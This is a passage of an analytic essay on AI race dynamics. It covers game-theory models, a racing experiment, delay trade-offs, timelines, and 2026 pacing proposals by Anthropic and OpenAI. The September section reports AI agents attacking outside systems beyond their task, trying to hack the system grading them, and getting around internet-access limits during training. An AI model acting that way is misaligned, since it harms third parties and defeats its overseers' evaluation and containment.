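For developers who can work 1.5 times as fast by being unsafe, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, regulation that enforces safety helps the developers themselves, because they would otherwise all become unsafe and earn less. Above 78%, they choose safety anyway, so regulation makes little difference. Below 33%, regulation slows them down and reduces their gains. With more than two developers, regulation helps over a wider range, because one careless developer can beat all the careful ones.

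The threat of retaliation does little to deter unsafe development in a short race. Some simulated developers start out safe and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round. An unsafe developer still beats them, because the lead it gains in the first round is enough to win the whole prize.

In a long race, the head start from being unsafe is worth very little because it lasts only one round. The rival then becomes unsafe too, and the two go on competing for perhaps a million rounds. Safe behaviour therefore spreads unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are low. An unsafe developer that is caught loses its income for that round, so monitoring matters more in a long race, where most of the income comes from the rounds rather than from the prize.

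Developers in a long race can be more careful than is good for them. Suppose two developers split a benefit of 4 per round, and each loses 1 by taking precautions. They gain 1 each per round if both are safe, and 2 each if both are unsafe, nobody monitors them and neither has a setback. Being unsafe is therefore better for them on average as long as the risk of a setback is below 50%. But retaliation can keep developers safe even when the risk is lower than that, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should then encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

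This conclusion makes sense when the risk is a failed product, but not when it is a catastrophe. The model measures social welfare by what developers gain on average, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. A company may reasonably accept a 20% chance of losing its profits in order to finish sooner, but the public would not accept a 20% chance of a disaster for that reason.

The model also understates the benefit of safety, because a safe developer gets none of the prize even if its unsafe rival has a setback. If the survivor could take the whole prize, a developer facing an unsafe rival at a 60% risk would average 60 per round by staying safe and 48 by being unsafe too. Safety would be the better response to an unsafe rival, reversing the original result. So before applying the model to AI, we would need to know whether an accident at one company would ruin only that company or shut down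 the whole field.

### When rivals can see each other slow down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, developers choose their level of safety once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep developing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so if both stop, the danger ends and both keep earning from what they have already built.

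If the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, each company wants to stop as long as the other does. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival already had. A company that reaches this point can stop first because it knows that its rival will notice and do the same. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep going forever because each expects the other to, and disaster is then certain.

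The companies also need to trust each other. Suppose each suspects the other might be a fanatic that would never stop racing. With little trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what they expect. With high trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Getting news about a rival faster can make things worse when trust is moderate, because a company may wait to see its rival stop instead of stopping first.

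Two months later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled companies that can slow down and speed up again. In this model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, while companies can develop AI at any speed up to 1. A disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means keeping AI level with safety research, and racing means developing AI at full speed.

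A company's profits grow with its own progress at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is the only stable choice if the risk of disaster is lower than this amount. A company that slows down alone loses more than if both slow down, because its rival keeps advancing, so only a higher risk would persuade it to slow down alone. The table shows the results for α = 2 and β = 1, with a risk that stays constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

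| Speed of safety research | Companies race | Either can happen | Companies pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Risk below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

In the middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because companies lose less speed by waiting for it. These companies count a disaster only as lost profit, so companies that also cared about harm to other people would start pacing at a lower risk.

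Hidden models make pacing harder. If a company can keep its best model secret for a while, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more from cheating. In the middle range, pacing can fail if the rival takes too long to find out. AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not learn for months how good those models are.

Secrecy is helpful in Armstrong's model but harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's because the developers can use information about their rivals differently. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use it only to judge how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to catch a rival that has broken its word and respond by speeding up. Armstrong's result is therefore a poor reason to keep AI development secret if developers are trying to slow down together.

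### How people behave in a race

The developers in these models follow rules that the researchers gave them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports an experiment in which people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

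The results did not support the predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

Players responded to each other instead. In the fullest analyses, which covered 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development next. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was less certain. Players who were ahead after a safe round tended to be more careful, but this result was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11).

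The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Every player also had an opponent, so we can't tell whether people would have taken fewer risks alone. Still, players reacted to their opponent's last move as we would expect in a stag hunt, where a player's best choice depends on the other's. This suggests that one developer's visible carelessness could spread to its rivals even if they understand the danger.

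### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the winner's prize is large and the follower can't copy the leader. If followers can catch up within months by copying methods or stealing an AI system, coming first is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut corners. But copying could also give a less careful developer a powerful AI system. None of the models compares these two effects.

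The models also assume that safety work mainly holds developers back. Some of it does slow them down, such as OpenAI's new monitoring of its training runs. But other safety work makes a product better, since customers prefer an AI agent that follows instructions to one that deletes their files. A company would do this work even in a fierce race. The models apply much better to precautions that customers never notice, such as protecting an AI system from foreign spies or delaying a training run.

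Each developer in the models is a single actor with a single goal. A real company has employees who can refuse to work on a project or tell the press about it, investors who might panic after an accident, and a government that could change the rules during the race. Han and colleagues mention that their own model also leaves out the possibility that unsafe behaviour would reduce public trust in AI and make the race longer. They also treat AGI as the prize in one race, although it may require solving several separate problems, each with its own timescale.

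Finally, nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, or how much faster they could go without precautions. Researchers can use the models to see which changes would make a race more dangerous, but the percentages are not forecasts. Real developers also have to guess how long the race will last, whereas those in Han's model know how many rounds remain. A developer that wrongly expects AGI in two years will behave as though it were in a short race, and its rivals may then copy it.

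## How beliefs about timing push actors to race or to slow down

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the United States therefore had to build it before China did. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, and it wants the United States to pause as soon as possible. Although their dates are similar, they give opposite advice because they disagree about the benefits and drawbacks of a delay.

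### When a delay pays

A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also gives rivals more time to get ahead. It is worth it if

risk removed × loss from a catastrophe > added chance that a rival wins × loss from a rival's win

Suppose a six-month delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 12% to 10% but raise the chance that a rival wins from 30% to 40%. The second change is five times as large as the first, so the delay is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is more than five times as bad as the rival's win. The table shows how the answer changes with the situation. All the numbers are invented.

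| Situation | Risk removed | Added chance that a rival wins | The delay pays if a catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, rival keeps going | 2 points | 10 points | More than 5 times as bad |
| Large lead, rival keeps going | 2 points | 1 point | More than half as bad |
| Rival slows down equally | 2 points | 0 points | Bad at all |
| Delay too short for the safety work | 0.1 points | 2 points | More than 20 times as bad |

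People also value the two losses very differently. An American official who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship everywhere might call it half as bad as human extinction. That official should reject the first delay in the table, while someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than a Chinese victory should accept it. If the rival is another American company with similar safety standards, the public loses very little if that rival wins, but the losing company's shareholders could lose a fortune. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to refuse a delay that would benefit everyone else.

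This version of the rule leaves out the possibility that some winners would be more careful than others. In a comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but a 60% chance if another company does. He concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic. The next table extends his example by assuming that Anthropic starts with a 50% chance of winning, and that if a company delays, the chance of its AI going well rises by ten percentage points.

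| What happens | Anthropic's chance of winning | Chance that things go well |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 50% | 70% |
| Anthropic stops for good | 0% | 60% |
| Anthropic delays and loses a little ground | 40% | 72% |
| Anthropic delays and loses more ground | 30% | 69% |
| Everyone delays | 50% | 80% |

With these numbers, someone at Anthropic could refuse to stop alone, accept a short delay alone, and lobby for a law that slows everyone down, all without contradiction. But the reasoning only works if Anthropic really is the safer developer. People at every company can believe this about their own, and if they all do, no company will stop while the others continue.

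### Why a near date can push either way

A delay can reduce risk more when AGI is close, because researchers then have models with dangerous abilities to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He sees today's models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

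A delay also harms a company more if AGI is close. If AGI is twenty years away, a company that loses six weeks has lost 0.6% of the time left and has two decades to make it up. If AGI is one year away, six weeks is 12% of the time left, and the company may never regain its place.

Because both sides of the rule grow, actors can't decide what to do from the date alone. The size of the lead often matters more. A country two years ahead can delay six months and still be a year and a half ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind.

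Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, so a government that expects AGI in two years may decide that its only options are to race or to pause alone. But it also has more reason to start negotiating immediately than a government that expects AGI later.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Aschenbrenner set out his argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that many people in Washington and Silicon Valley read. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithms from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that hundreds of millions of copies of an automated researcher could then make a decade of progress in about a year. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

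He argued from these premises that the United States must not let China get there first. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much better, and he expected the American government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, much as it had run the Manhattan Project.

He also thought winning would help with safety. The leader would face its most dangerous months during the rapid improvement from AGI to superintelligence, and it could slow down then if it was a year or two ahead, but not if it was only a month or two ahead. The United States could offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for an agreement once it was clear that the United States would win.

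In terms of the rule, Aschenbrenner proposes building a large lead now so that a later delay does less harm. This is a better argument than "race because they are racing", and Anthropic is a small example of a developer using its lead this way. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic kept developing other models in the meantime, so this shows that a leader may delay a product, which is much easier than delaying the research that keeps it ahead.

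The plan could fail in two ways. Racing to build a lead may make China race too, as in the security dilemma, so the effort to get two years ahead could leave the United States only months ahead. The leader may also fail to recognise when to stop, or be unwilling to stop when its research is going fastest and a decisive advantage seems within reach. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, much less than the lead Aschenbrenner wanted.

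### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to this kind of argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that anyone who believes both should not race.

Katzke and Futerman first argue that a race could lead to war. If China understands that it will be at America's mercy once the United States has superintelligence, it has a strong reason to prevent that, by sabotage or even by attacking data centres. The more decisive the advantage, the more risk a rival would take to stop someone else from gaining it. They also argue that a race would leave less time to make sure people could control the system. Finally, they argue that even if the United States won and could control the system, it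 could destroy what it was trying to protect, because a few people in the American government or an American company would hold enough power to ignore courts and elections.

They conclude that superintelligence presents governments with a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. In this situation, being able to check what a rival is doing matters more to a country than winning.

Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race could provoke a war is the strongest part of their case because it starts from the racers' own premise. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide everything can't also assume that China will let the United States build it unopposed. But the argument depends on China believing this too. The evidence for a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence is thin, which suggests that Beijing may not expect a decisive advantage soon. If so, a preventive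 attack is less likely than they fear, but the United States also has less need to race.

Both sides' arguments depend on a short timeline. If superintelligence were thirty years away, China would have little reason to bomb a data centre now, and Aschenbrenner would have little reason to want the government in charge of AI companies by 2028.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise depends on timing. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

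The promise follows from the delay rule. If the rival is careful and shares OpenAI's values, little is lost when it wins, and ending the competition would remove the pressure on both to cut corners. Under the two-year condition, OpenAI only has to stop competing when the danger is near.

Some forecasts suggest that a company may already be close enough to AGI to trigger OpenAI's promise. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, and Amodei gave about even odds in February 2026 that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years. But the promise has several loopholes, because OpenAI decides whether another company is close, whether that company is careful and whether OpenAI itself is further ahead. Companies are often only weeks apart, so OpenAI can usually argue that it is ahead.

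Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, but OpenAI has shown no public sign of considering it. In September 2026, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Whatever the formal status of its promise to help, OpenAI is behaving as if no trigger has been met.

### What long timelines do

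Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has much less reason to cut corners this year. A delay of a few months matters little, and there is time to develop safety methods, train inspectors and negotiate rules. In Han and colleagues' models, a long race also gives developers time to retaliate against a careless rival, so developers gain less from being careless.

But a long timeline is also a reason not to slow down now. If nothing dangerous will exist for twenty years, a pause in 2027 would delay new medicines and barely reduce risk. Amodei raised this objection in 2023. Expecting AGI to arrive late can therefore make an actor worry less about its rivals but also oppose limits more strongly.

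Long timelines also bring new rivals, because each year better algorithms and cheaper chips let more companies and countries afford a given level of AI. Suppose each developer capable of building AGI has a 95% chance of handling it safely. The chance that all of them handle it safely is 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty. If a delay let safety researchers raise the 95% to 99%, the chance for twenty developers would be 82%, higher than the original 77% for five, so extra time is worth having if they use it well.

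The history of nuclear weapons shows that more time can help governments reach an agreement but also lets more countries build the technology. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and efforts to put the technology under international control failed the following year. By 1964 five countries had nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, but it then helped keep the number of nuclear powers far lower than many people had feared.

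The case for export controls also depends on timing. Denying China the best chips could matter a great deal if AGI arrives in three years, because China can't build equally good ones by then. If AGI takes twenty years, the same controls might mainly encourage China to develop its own chip industry. An American official who expects a long contest may therefore care less about blocking chip sales and more about keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

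### The employees who asked for a brake

By mid-2026, many people building frontier AI believed that automated AI research was close. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatures by the end of the year. It warns that progress could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

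The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. This position makes sense for people who are unsure when AGI will arrive. Building a way to inspect data centres could take years, and governments that waited until they were certain they needed it would be too late. Governments that started early would have wasted some money if AGI turned out to be far away.

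The signatories include senior people from competing companies, such as Pachocki of OpenAI, Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as all wanting to slow down but unable to risk doing it alone. If the signatories mean what they say, a stag hunt is a better description. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would want to keep racing even if it knew that the others had slowed down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That would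 be a good way to solve a stag hunt, where each player needs to know what the others will do, but it would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma.

Signing a statement is cheap, however, and the signatories were speaking for themselves. Their companies could still behave differently.

### September: Amodei's first essay and OpenAI's pause

Amodei's September essay argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

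He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two need cooperation from rivals, and that cooperation would move Anthropic from the fourth row of its table of outcomes above to the last.

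Altman answered the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit evaluators with the same access. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a downside but thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

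OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models later that month, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. The pause followed a series of security failures, including one in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI later said that the pause had seriously hurt its competitive position. By the end of November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, but it was still unclear whether the pause had fully ended.

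This is good evidence that a leading company will stop work in the middle of a fierce competition. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about timing affect that decision, because OpenAI stopped after its own systems had misbehaved. A company that expected AGI in 2040 would also have had to fix a training system whose agents kept escaping.

Trump rejected the whole idea. His remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" contains no date, but under the delay rule the reasoning holds without one. If a rival's victory means losing everything, almost any delay that helps the rival is a mistake, whether AGI is two years away or twenty. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, objected on different grounds, arguing that Amodei should not run an AI company if he sincerely thinks the technology might wipe people out, according to Freedom Bunker.

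RogerDearnaley's example, with its 80% and 60%, is one answer to Sacks, since a person could think AI very dangerous and still expect their own company to reduce the danger. Mowshowitz finds that answer unconvincing in practice. Amodei says Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them, and that this works best if Anthropic leads. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pushes everyone to develop superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence the others, which makes the extra speed harder to justify.

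### November: the six-week delay and the waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

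Anthropic continued small-scale research and development during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others.

The essay also proposes a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks before they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. A government agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait that exempts safety and security research.

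The waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Suppose each doubling required one new model and the developer did nothing else during a 75-day wait. Each doubling would then take at least two and a half months, however good the AI became at research. The first six doublings would take about 39 months instead of 24, and growth could never become infinite.

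A fixed wait also slows research more as research gets faster. Adding 75 days to a year-long project cuts its speed by about a sixth, but adding 75 days to a month-long one makes it take more than three times as long. Progress could therefore stay fairly fast at first, and people would get time to study each new model when they were most likely to lose track of what AI was doing.

In practice, a developer would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter than in this example. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The figures for the two waiting periods are medians of wide distributions and assume developers keep to the wait throughout the acceleration.

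| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's model predicts that the six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he is measuring the delay to the start of one training run, not to dangerous capabilities. If researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, the later run makes up most of the lost time.

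If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up little of its lead by delaying, but the delay also gave the world little extra time to prepare. Its main benefit would be the security and alignment work itself, since thieves who steal a model's weights get the benefit of everything the company spent on training it.

### Is a year enough?

Those who want to slow down disagree most about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe, even with AI helping with the research. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants development to stop altogether. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic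 is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous level once AI is improving itself. A 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Lifland estimates that even the longer wait Amodei wants Congress to impose would add two to five months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

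The delay rule shows why the time needed for safety work matters. If a team needs five years to solve a safety problem and gets two months, the delay may remove almost no risk, as in the last row of the first table, while a rival still gains two months. Someone who thinks safety needs one more year can support modest delays for the risk they remove, but someone who thinks it needs five has to value them for other reasons. Lifland, for example, says a 14-day wait would be useful practice for longer ones.

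Competition with China also limits how long the United States can wait alone. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If China didn't slow down at all, a wait that delayed American progress by 3.5 to 5 months could use up 30% to 80% of that lead. A delay of many years would be several times longer than the lead itself. Chinese developers that rely on copying American models would slow down too, so the real loss might be smaller.

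For this reason Lifland thinks the United States needs China's agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

His plan risks letting China use the pause to catch up and then refuse a deal. But a pause would be much more convincing than a speech, because the United States would have to give something up. In a stag hunt, one side has to persuade the other that it will hold back, and a signal that requires little sacrifice may not do that.

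Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, the world would lose the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The first reason would not apply if China also paused, but the other two would remain, so the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition comes from competition.

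### Limits that don't depend on a date

People who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 will rarely agree on how long to pause. They might find it easier to agree on a limit that applies only when AI reaches a certain level of capability, because it would take effect soon if progress is fast and impose no burden for years if progress is slow.

Pachocki proposed a limit of this kind in OpenAI's November post on perplexity. Developers would agree not to go past a certain level of pretraining until they reached a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. At its recent pace, OpenAI could be only months from the scores at which he expects new transformative abilities. He also expects that alignment research won't speed up enough to allow pretraining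 to advance as fast as AI could make it.

The measure has serious weaknesses, as Pachocki admits. Companies test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and the scores don't reflect gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including reasoning models.

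Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips, but letting a company cross Pachocki's threshold would require somebody to judge whether its safety methods were good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes about this. However, a cap on computing power would not account for improvements in efficiency. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, makes this point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, so perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone.

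Altman and Brockman replied to the debate hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Webtekno reports that these limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards at each new level. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were too far beyond their understanding. They want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

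Unlike Amodei, they propose no way to enforce the limits, a serious omission because a company that exceeds a voluntary limit gains most when everyone else respects it. But OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The same post describes AI research in 2028 as a "tandem" of people and machines, a retreat from the company's earlier goal of a fully autonomous researcher.

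### Can anyone check the delay?

A delay that rivals can't see does little to make them slow down. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original date for pretraining and won't see pretraining start, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work.

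Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. In an October filing, made before it listed its shares, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in that filing could bring legal trouble, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. The filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay by October, before it made headlines on 30 November.

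A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible at a company whose staff care so much about safety, but the chance of a leak is a poor basis for an agreement with a competitor.

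Evaluators inside the company could solve part of the problem of verifying a slowdown if they saw the training schedule and the records of how each model was used. Mowshowitz says companies have so far not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition therefore makes a slowdown harder to verify.

Critics also suspect that Amodei wants rules to hold back Anthropic's rivals. Freedom Bunker quotes one who says Anthropic is behind and wants the others to wait. It also quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who says rules that only rich companies can follow would protect the leaders. A company could benefit from the law whether it was behind or ahead. Nobody can read Amodei's motives, so it is better to ask whether the same rule would make sense if a different company had proposed it. A waiting period would make sense whoever proposed it, as long as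 outside evaluators checked it at every frontier company.

### Did shorter timelines cause the slowdown?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone if its safety measures fell behind. By November it was delaying a training run on its own and asking for a law to slow all developers. In the meantime, its leaders had become more convinced that AI was speeding up AI research, which suggests that expecting AGI sooner made them more cautious.

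Other things changed in the same months, however. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. RogerDearnaley suspects that American companies had also become less worried about China because they had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, their lead was safer and they had less to lose by delaying, so the date may have mattered less than Amodei's essays suggest.

Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Signs of rapid progress therefore don't necessarily make a company stop releasing models. The releases don't show that Google ignored the risk, since developers may work on safety without announcing it.

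Experiments could isolate the effect of beliefs about timing, but the existing games were not designed to. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, the race had the same expected length for every player. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw races destabilise the simulated world, and international agreements emerge but prove fragile. These are observations by the people who ran the games, who did not compare teams that expected AGI soon with teams that expected it late. A direct test would give two groups the same game, tell one that AGI was three years away and the other fifteen, and count how often each chose to cut corners, pause or negotiate.

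## Whether the race can end

Several critics argue that the competition in AI, unlike a race, will never end, so a lead is worth only what it brings in while it lasts. The law professors Arbel and Tokson make the fullest case for this in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). They argue that military AI has no finish line, because each side can always add another capability, and that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Being first also brings little lasting income, because people can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. Unlike a social network, which keeps its users because their friends are on it, a chatbot is just as useful if nobody else has it.

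Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long said something similar. In 2025 he called AI "a long-term, infinite race", as Cove reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. In July 2026 he rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint" and said that people would keep using AI forever, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

Nvidia would profit from an endless race more than almost anyone, because it sells chips to most of the developers. It expected to lose $5.5 billion when Washington restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025. Huang was also speaking just after Kimi K3, a cheap and powerful model from Moonshot AI, helped set off a fall in chip shares, and he assured investors that "Free AI should be great for chips." OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were warning about the Chinese open ones. Semafor's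 *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who feared a "dystopian hellscape". Each side's opinion suits its business, so neither is much evidence of whether the race can end.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in particular will happen on the day somebody builds AGI. They expect countries to stay roughly level in inventing AI because hundreds of thousands of people know how to work on it. In their view, the important difference between countries will be how well they put AI to use, which takes decades. If they are right, a lead of a few months in building AGI would hardly matter.

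### Is there a finish line?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the atomic bomb was a good finish line for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and changed the war at once. They expect AGI to be neither obvious when it arrives nor immediate in its effects. The events of late 2026 fit their prediction. Huang and Brockman both said in September that AGI had arrived, and the other companies kept releasing models as before.

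But if a developer's AI began to improve itself quickly, that developer might become impossible to catch months before anyone, including the developer, was sure the race was over. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and that it might bring sudden changes, so they want early warning systems for it. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where a decisive advantage would matter most.

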